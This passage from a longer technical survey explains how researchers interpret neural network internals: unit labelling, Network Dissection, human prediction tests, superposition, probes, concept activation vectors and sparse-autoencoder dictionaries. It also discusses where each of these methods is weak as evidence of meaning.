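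In ResNet, only a small fraction of the units passed this threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues (2018) removed units and found that performance on individual classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This is a guess, because removing a few units would also have small effects if many units carried the same information. The results are good evidence against a single airplane unit but much weaker evidence against a group of units that represents airplanes together.

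Leavitt and Morcos, whom Freiesleben also cites, trained networks with a reward or penalty for units that respond differently to different classes. Discouraging such specialised units sometimes improved a network's performance, and encouraging them made it worse. Networks therefore do not seem to need units that specialise in one class, and there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce a unit dedicated to hubcaps.

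If a network relies partly on concepts that people lack, it is unclear whether a faithful explanation could satisfy anyone. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as faithful only if its steps closely match the model's activations at each layer, so predicting the right output is not enough. They conjecture that people can understand what networks learn when they learn to handle new cases, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. They argue that research into the workings of networks can succeed only if this conjecture is true.

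Freiesleben's definition allows some optimism, because people can learn new concepts. Researchers could collect images with the sweater texture, name the texture, and check whether people can learn to recognize it in new photographs. If they can, it has become a human concept, and an explanation that mentions it could be both faithful and satisfying to anyone who has learned it. A customer who wants a quick answer may still find the explanation useless, because a good explanation in Miller's sense fits what the listener already knows.

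Some patterns are too faint or too complicated to learn this way. An engineer may be content with a formula or an enlarged picture of such a pattern, but most people will not be. An honest explanation for them is partial and includes how much of the decision familiar concepts account for. If raising the hubcap unit's activation closes a third of the gap between "building" and "car", the explanation can give that fraction and attribute the rest to patterns nobody has yet named.

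## Reading single units and concept directions

Researchers label a network's internal patterns in two ways. They can pick a unit and find which inputs activate it, or pick a concept and look for a matching direction in a layer's activations. Most of these methods date from 2009 to 2018. Many researchers have since moved to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from the activations themselves, but they still use the older techniques to determine what each direction responds to.

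### Images that activate a unit

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation, and look at the top few. If the nine highest-ranked photographs all show hubcaps, the unit probably has something to do with hubcaps. But all nine are likely to show tyres and asphalt too, so the unit may be responding to those instead. The top photographs also provide little information about how the unit responds to the rest of the collection.

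In feature visualisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, a program instead creates an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + η ∇h(x)

where h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, ∇h(x) is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. An adversarial attack changes pixels in much the same way. As Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, explain, the plain version of this search tends to produce adversarial patterns on ordinary networks. Programs therefore shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, which favours patterns that survive such changes. The results look much better, but people chose these constraints partly for that reason, so a readable image is weaker evidence than it seems.

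In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to golf balls, tennis balls, footballs and baseballs. These balls look different and appear in different surroundings, so Browne and Swift regard the unit as a good match for the everyday concept of a sports ball. Olah's group also found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Cats and foxes look alike, but neither resembles a car, so researchers call a unit like this polysemantic. A counterfactual explanation that mentioned this unit would be ambiguous, because a higher activation could indicate a cat or a car.

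### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human viewer with an automatic comparison. They used Broden, a collection of images with labels for the areas that show each of 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials and many scenes, textures and colours. A convolutional unit computes an activation at every position in an image, which gives a map of where it responds. For each unit, the program

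1. finds the threshold T that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection
2. enlarges each map to the size of its image and marks the area above T
3. compares the marked area M with the labelled area L for every concept
4. gives the unit the label of the best-matching concept, if the score is above 0.04

The score is the shared area as a fraction of the total, added up over the images:

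score = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The overlap needed to reach the cut-off depends on the size of the concept. A unit that marks 100 pixels needs an overlap of 8 pixels if the concept also covers 100, but about 42 if the concept covers 1,000, since 42 / (1,100 − 42) ≈ 0.04. Even if all the unit's pixels fell within this larger concept, it would score only 0.1, so a fairly reliable unit can have a low score.

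Bau and colleagues asked people to check the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with an earlier human description of 194 of the 256 units. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of those, or about 54% of all units in the layer, compared with about 22% in the first layer. Sometimes both descriptions fit. For example, the program labelled one unit "chequered" where people had written "windows", and the images alone don't show which label is right.

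Szegedy and colleagues had concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256-dimensional activation vectors of the same layer. Reversing the rotation before the next stage leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the rotated layer contains the same information. But the program found 80% fewer different concepts in the rotated layer. In this network at least, single units match human concepts much better than random directions do.

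*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, a network trained to distinguish 365 types of scene. None of the training labels named airplanes as objects, yet unit 150 in the last convolutional layer responded to them. On a different set of photographs, a simple threshold on this unit separated two airplane classes from 998 other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, so it can hide false alarms like the hubcap unit's. If accuracy were 85.6% in each group and 2 in every 1,000 images showed airplanes, only about 1 in 85 firings would be correct.

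The 2020 study also tested whether the network uses such units, by setting their outputs to zero. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four units lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5% but hardly changed accuracy over all 365 classes. When the researchers kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. Results for the other classes were similar.

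Removing a group of units can do far more damage than removing one, so Freiesleben's guess that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would do little harm is less plausible. However, Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy, not by their labels. Their result shows that a small group of units matters for each class, but not that the units matter because they respond to snow or trees.

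### Tests with people

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict what activates it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit in GoogLeNet and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised examples and 92% with natural photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. With a single example, the figures were 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but natural photographs had the advantage in both.

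Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task to test whether larger networks are easier to interpret. They tested more than 1,900 participants on 767 units from nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on about a million to 400 million images. Participants scored about 80% with natural photographs on all nine networks, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, one of the oldest.

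Even that 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs. Scores dropped sharply even when the photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and with synthesised images they fell almost to chance. Participants had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme inputs but had learned little about how it usually behaves.

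A high score also does not show that a unit has a single meaning. If a polysemantic unit's examples include cats and cars, a participant can easily choose a photograph of a car over one of a lake.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another weakness. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out one answer. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% and 80%, respectively. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, with gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32.

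Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests in which participants do not choose between images. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a response, and a score of 50 is chance level. In the other, they describe the pattern in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The tests used directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single units.

| Network | Training data | Click score | Confidence |
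|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 3.68 |

Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest click score, so people's confidence that they understand a network is a poor guide to whether they do. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower click scores. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and interpretability, but with only six networks, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

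### Superposition

Polysemantic units are to be expected if a layer represents more concepts than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores this idea in small artificial networks, but two units and three concepts are enough to explain it. Suppose a layer represents each concept by a direction, drawn as an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

cat = (0.5, 0.87)
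car = (0.5, −0.87)
building = (−1, 0)

The numbers in each pair are the activations of the first and second units, in that order. The dot product of two arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 here for every pair of arrows.

When a photograph shows several of these things, their arrows add up to the layer's activation vector h. A later layer can read a concept by taking the dot product of h with that concept's arrow and treating negative results as zero. For a photograph of a cat, the readings are 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the other two, which become zero. The layer can therefore represent any one of the three concepts without error when it appears alone. If a photograph shows a cat and a car, each of their readings is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half what it should be. With all three together, the arrows cancel out and every reading is zero.

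This arrangement is useful when concepts are rare. If each of three concepts appears independently in 1% of photographs, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. The network can therefore represent the third concept with only occasional errors.

With a for the strength of each concept, the first unit's activation is

h₁ = 0.5 a(cat) + 0.5 a(car) − a(building)

The first unit's activation rises equally for cats and cars, and only the second unit's activation distinguishes them. Turning the three concept directions cannot remove this problem. Each direction has a non-zero entry for at least one unit, so there are at least three such entries across two units, and one unit must have at least two of them. The same argument applies to any layer with more concept directions than units.

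A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two units can represent two concepts at right angles without overlap, but if the concepts' directions lie at 45 degrees to the units' axes, both units respond to both concepts. Rotating the axes would then give each concept its own unit, which is impossible in superposition.

Overlapping directions may also make networks vulnerable to attack. Suppose 400 other concepts each have a dot product of 0.05 with "cat". Raising each of them by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as a real cat would. Few concepts are active in an ordinary photograph, so the network can learn to ignore the small errors they cause, but an attacker can make many small errors add up. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation across pixels.

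Gorton and Lewis tested this link in toy networks trained to compress 100 concepts into 20 units and then recover them. They increased superposition by making the concepts rarer. Vulnerability to attacks mostly rose with superposition but dipped when the networks arranged concepts in opposite pairs, so vulnerability does not depend only on the amount of superposition.

Nobody knows the true concepts in ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, by how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations. Their finding that robust training reduces superposition in ResNet18 depends on this measure. In the last stage of the network, an attack with many small steps raised the average number of active directions in the autoencoder from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

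These results fit the proposal, but testing the causal claim would require directly changing the amount of superposition in a real network, and nobody has a way to do that.

### Linear probes and control tasks

If concepts do not line up with single units, it makes sense to look for directions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) accordingly counts any single number computed from the input as a "unit", including a weighted sum of activations. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum that predicts a concept someone has chosen in advance. To find a direction for snow, researchers record a layer's activation vectors h for photographs with and without snow, and train

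p = σ(w·h + c)

where p is the predicted probability of snow and σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and c, so the network stays the same. The weights w give the concept direction.

A probe may learn something the network does not represent. In a layer with 4,096 units, a linear probe can usually fit any labels for 4,097 photographs, even random ones. Researchers therefore test probes on new photographs, but if most of the snowy photographs show ski resorts, a probe for snow can still do well by recognising ski resorts.

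A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the method for language in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. For photographs, one could give each type of scene a random label, such as 1 for ski resorts and kitchens and 0 for beaches, and train a second probe to predict it. Suppose the snow probe is right 92% of the time and the control probe 88%. The probe can evidently learn an arbitrary list of scenes, so its success with snow is weak evidence that the layer represents snow. If the control probe reached only 60%, the evidence would be much stronger.

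### Concept activation vectors

A probe does not show whether the network uses the direction it finds. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to measure how a class score responds to a chosen concept. They train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that show the concept from those of other images. The concept activation vector v has length one and points from the classifier's boundary, at right angles, towards the concept. The sensitivity of the class score is

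S = ∇g(h)·v

where g is the part of the network that computes the score from the activation vector h. If the gradient is (2, −0.5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and a step of 0.1 along v raises the score by about 0.08. Kim and colleagues summarise a class by the share of its photographs for which S is positive. If the share for stripes and zebras is 0.9, a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score in 90% of zebra photographs, although the share does not show by how much.

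The choice of examples can change the result completely. For example, a layer might have one unit for hubcaps and one for asphalt, while the car score depends only on asphalt, with gradient (0, 2). Hubcap photographs usually also show a road, so their average activations are (1.0, 0.9). To keep the arithmetic simple, v here points from the average activations of the comparison photographs to those of the hubcap photographs.

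| Comparison photographs | Average activations | v | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subjects | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.75, 0.66) | 1.33 |
| Roads without hubcaps | (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 0 |

With random comparison photographs, the car score appears to depend on hubcaps even though it doesn't. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and check that the result differs from what a meaningless vector gives. This guards against chance results, but here every random set would lead to the same mistake.

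In superposition, a score can be sensitive to movement along a concept's correct direction even when it doesn't depend on that concept. In the layer with three arrows, suppose a score depends only on buildings and falls by 1 when h moves one unit towards "building". Its gradient is (1, 0), so its sensitivity along the cat direction is 0.5.

The result also depends on the layer. Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in AlexNet's early layers, so a vector trained there on hubcaps might capture little more than shiny surfaces. If the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear class score, the gradient is the same for every photograph. S is then positive for every photograph in the class or for none, so the share can only be 1 or 0.

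### Which standards of meaning the methods can meet

Browne and Swift ask for a reliable correlation with a concept, whereas Harding also requires that the network use the information and that the activation can be wrong. The methods differ in how far they can establish the first two:

| Method | Correlation with a concept | Use by later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating or synthesised images | Suggest a concept, but show only extreme responses | Not tested |
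| Network Dissection | Measured for the concepts in its collection | Tested only if researchers also change the units |
| Linear probe | Measured, if new images and a control task support it | Not tested |
| Concept activation vector | Measured by the accuracy of its classifier | Tested for small steps along the vector, which may mix several concepts |

Any correlation is established only for the inputs researchers have tried. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, point out that a match on some samples does not guarantee a match on others, and that checking every possible input is not feasible. There are about 10³⁰ possible images of just 10 by 10 black or white pixels.

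None of these methods includes Harding's test for misrepresentation.

Teleosemantic theories also require evidence about how the unit came to respond as it does. Researchers can get some of this evidence by applying Network Dissection to copies of a network saved during training. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues saw object detectors begin to appear after about 10,000 training steps. They also found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs, and suggested that units come to represent what the task requires. To show that a unit responds to hubcaps because this helped the network recognise cars, researchers would also have to measure the unit's effect on the loss while the response was developing.

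## Reading learned dictionaries of features

Probes and concept activation vectors find only concepts that someone thought to look for. Dictionary learning instead starts by finding a large set of directions that together account for a layer's activations, and people then work out what each direction responds to. If the layer stores concepts in superposition, this might recover concepts that no single unit matches.

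The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. Most of this research is about language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation vector for each token at every layer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, one for each dictionary feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write this as

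z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

In these equations σ is a function that sets negative values, and in some versions small ones, to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary feature. The rebuilt vector ĥ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in z, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z)

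The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The penalty is often the sum of the strengths, which favours using few features at a time. Without a limit like this, a dictionary with more features than the layer has dimensions could rebuild every activation from almost any set of directions.

The two-unit layer with three concepts shows how this works. Its directions were (0.5, 0.87) for "cat", (0.5, −0.87) for "car" and (−1, 0) for "building". A photograph of a cat and a car gives h = (1, 0), from which the dot products recovered each concept at only half strength. An encoder can do better because its weights may differ from the decoder's directions. Suppose they are (1, 0.58) for "cat", (1, −0.58) for "car" and (−1, 0) for "building", with all constants at zero. Then

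z(cat) = 1 × 1 + 0.58 × 0 = 1
z(car) = 1 × 1 − 0.58 × 0 = 1
z(building) = −1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = −1, which becomes 0

and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0), the original activation. Only the first unit was active, but the autoencoder has split its activation into a cat and a car.

The same encoder fails on a photograph of a cat and a building. For this photograph, h = (−0.5, 0.87), so the strength of "cat" is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and the encoder misses the cat. An encoder this simple cannot get every combination right, and training favours the ones that occur most often.

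The penalty also pushes the strengths below their correct values. With α = 0.1, the correct strengths for the cat and the car give a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Lowering both strengths to 0.9 adds a reconstruction error of 0.01 but reduces the penalty to 0.18, so the total loss falls to 0.19. TopK autoencoders avoid this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

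### How features get names

Nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers leave most of the naming to language models. The procedure in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, has four steps:

1. Collect passages in which the feature is active.
2. Have a language model write a description of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and have it predict which ones activate the feature.
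4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions. Variants include "detection", in which the judge picks out passages that contain an activating token, and "fuzzing", in which the judge sees passages with particular tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. An older method, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the judge predict how strongly the feature responds to each token, but this takes much more computation.

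The third step checks the description, because one that sounds right will still fail if it does not predict the activations. But how much a good score proves depends on the passages. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. About 32,000 features scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored above 0.8. Like the balanced photograph set for the hubcap unit, this test overstates how well a description works when the feature is rarely active in ordinary text.

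Scores also depend on whether the test includes the feature's strongest examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found much lower scores on randomly chosen text alone than on a mixture of random and top examples. Dictionary features still scored higher than the other kinds of direction in the comparison.

Some automatic names are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe a feature that almost perfectly separated Italian places from others but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Bender and colleagues examined a feature in the vision network CLIP that was automatically named "tracks". Pairs of images that differed in this feature showed that it stood for a central view down a receding railway track rather than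 rails anywhere in the picture.

### Large dictionaries and what they contain

In 2024 researchers showed that the method works on large commercial models. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One of Anthropic's features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

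The best evidence that people can understand dictionary features in vision networks comes from Colin and colleagues' clicking test, in which participants scored well above chance for all six networks. Dictionaries can also reveal something new about a particular classifier. Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 features from CLIP to study a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. They found that it relied partly on railway tracks, a shortcut that earlier work on the same photographs had not reported. Browsing the features with the strongest activations would not have revealed this, because the dominant feature in the photographs was "trains", which does not distinguish the two classes.

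Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature in Google's language model Gemma 2 9B that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences. It often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, an established set of sentences that experts had marked as grammatical or not, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. They then had three other language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. Over all the sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate, and the probe had also identified many of the labeling errors.

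### Dictionaries of untrained networks

A method for finding what a network has learned should give different results for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with several randomised versions:

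- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, except that the model kept the trained vectors that stand for tokens at its input and output

As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if that token had appeared before.

The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text for each version. The dictionaries had 64 features per dimension of the layer, with 32 active at a time. A language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each dictionary, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The control scored close to chance, but the randomised models scored about as well as the trained one in many settings, especially when the models were large.

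A likely reason is that a random network still receives meaningful text. Suppose the input vectors are x = Dz, where z lists which few of many concepts are present and D holds their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active, so an autoencoder can recover them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which this argument does not cover. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may preserve this sparse structure or even strengthen it, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

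Many features of the randomised networks responded to a single word, which makes them easy to describe and predict. One was active on "papers" and another on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The "Stark" feature was responding to a string of letters, but its automatic description was about people or entities that possess or have authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept.

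To capture this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models entropy rose towards the later layers, whereas in the randomised ones the features remained tied to a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

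Heap and colleagues therefore object to using a high average naming score as evidence that a dictionary has found what the network learned, but they do not conclude that dictionaries of trained networks are meaningless. In some earlier studies, training did make a clear difference. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained from random networks by their naming scores, though only in models with a single layer, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) recovered much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

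A good naming score is evidence that a feature meets Harding's information condition. Activations in a random network carry information about which words are present, but the network doesn't use it to perform any task. Naming scores don't measure whether later layers use a feature, which a counterfactual explanation requires.

### Comparison with plain probes

If dictionary features correspond to concepts the network uses, they should make it easier to detect a concept from a few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 dictionary features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. For comparison, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier directly on the network's activations.

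They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. They mainly tested whether adding dictionary probes to a set of ordinary classifiers, then picking whichever did best on validation data for each task, improved results. With plenty of data, this method picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than with the ordinary classifiers alone.

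The researchers had expected dictionaries to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tried

- between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- training and test sets in which 5% to 95% of the examples were positive
- training labels of which up to half were wrong
- test data that differed from the training data, for example in another language

Dictionary probes gave no overall advantage in any of these. In one task, a single feature recognised sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English, the language in which the researchers had tested it, but not for French.

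Bricken and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a small advantage for dictionary probes on one data set. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such a result. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, dictionary probes did better on 2.2% of the tasks. When only the dictionary probes could use every token, they did better on 19.6% of the 60 tasks in this test. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a learned weighting.

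Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in the title of their paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. All 113 tasks specify the concept in advance and supply labels, which is what a probe needs. Nobody could have trained a probe for railway tracks without first suspecting that tracks mattered. The comparison is still relevant to discovery, because Kantamneni and colleagues could often use ordinary probes to find the same unexpected patterns that a dictionary revealed. For example, a dictionary feature for punctuation separated texts by ChatGPT from texts by people, which exposed a flaw in the dataset, in which the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation. However, a probe yields only one direction per task, while a dictionary can separate several reasons for the same answer.

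Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even the network's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. Their results are stronger evidence against using dictionaries to detect known concepts than against the claim that individual features are meaningful.

### Repeated training

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If a dictionary contains the concepts that the network uses, a second one trained from different starting weights should contain them too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order and matched their features to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

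Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a layer of Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The features without a counterpart were harder to describe on average, but some had excellent scores. The table shows three pairs, with the naming scores in brackets. Paulo and Belrose picked the first pair because its scores differed so much.

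| Similarity | Feature in the first dictionary | Partner in the second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words (0.56) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after numbers (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

Someone who trained only the second dictionary would probably never have found the feature for Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the network represents.

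Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that better training can make dictionaries much more consistent. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from TopK dictionaries of a language model. The lower figures are shares of features that match, so this average conflicts with them less than it seems to. If 60% of the features had perfect partners and the other 40% had partners with a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80.

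Song and colleagues also cite a theorem on when a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features. It requires that no two different combinations of up to k features produce the same activation, that the dictionary rebuild the data perfectly, and that the data be varied enough. The number of examples that guarantees uniqueness is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features. For an artificial data set with 16 features and k = 3, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800 examples. For a real dictionary, it is far more examples than any collection of text contains. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since TopK dictionaries recovered the 16 artificial features with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000 examples. Dictionaries with an ordinary penalty reached 0.63. On real language models, though, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with a penalty overlapped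 more than TopK ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues reply instead that the features that fail to reappear matter less. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, which averaged about 75%. Many features appeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

The researchers then removed features and fed the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2. Stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones, so to compensate, they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions much less. This is evidence that the network uses what the stable features represent, at least as a group. The unstable features mostly concerned spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their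 descriptions, but in only 11% of those for stable features.

The directions of the unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every dictionary. This can happen if, for example, a vision network represents hue as a circle in a plane. One dictionary might cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either can reconstruct every hue, but the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would count as shared. Both dictionaries capture real structure in the network, and only the division into three parts is arbitrary. An explanation that the output would have changed if one of these features had been stronger would then depend partly on the autoencoder's random starting weights.

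More training data makes features more repeatable, but the usual quality scores may not show this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million activations. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Naming scores did not consistently improve with more data, and in several settings they got worse. Good reconstruction and well-named features therefore do not guarantee that another training run would find the same features.

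Researchers can deal with this by training several dictionaries and keeping the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that were most stable across many runs, and these dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Fel and colleagues (2025) instead tie the directions in dictionaries for vision networks to examples in the data. But Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may limit what a dictionary can represent.

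Small changes to a text can also alter which of a dictionary's features are active while the language model's own activations barely change, as Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Words the network is ready to use

A newer approach starts from the words a language model can output, so it needs no separate naming step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this approach, called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages an activation's effect on later outputs over many contexts, which reveals the concepts the model is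 "poised to verbalize".

Like a concept activation vector, the lens relies on the slope of the output. But it doesn't need example photographs or passages for each concept, so a badly chosen comparison set cannot distort the result. It uses the network's later layers to link a representation to a word, whereas a dictionary feature is named by another model's guess about a set of passages. The lens therefore comes closer to meeting Harding's condition of use.

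An average effect can still be wrong for a particular text. If raising an activation increases the score of "Paris" by 0.8 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.6 in the other half, the average effect is an increase of 0.1, which is far from the effect in either half. To check an interpretation for one text, researchers have to change the activation on that text and see whether the output changes as expected.

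Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations they found resemble the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, a small set of contents available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains inaccessible. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that these representations occur in a band of intermediate layers. If that is right, the lens covers only part of what the network computes, and an explanation based on it could omit a cause that the model never puts into words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which gives the method some independent support.

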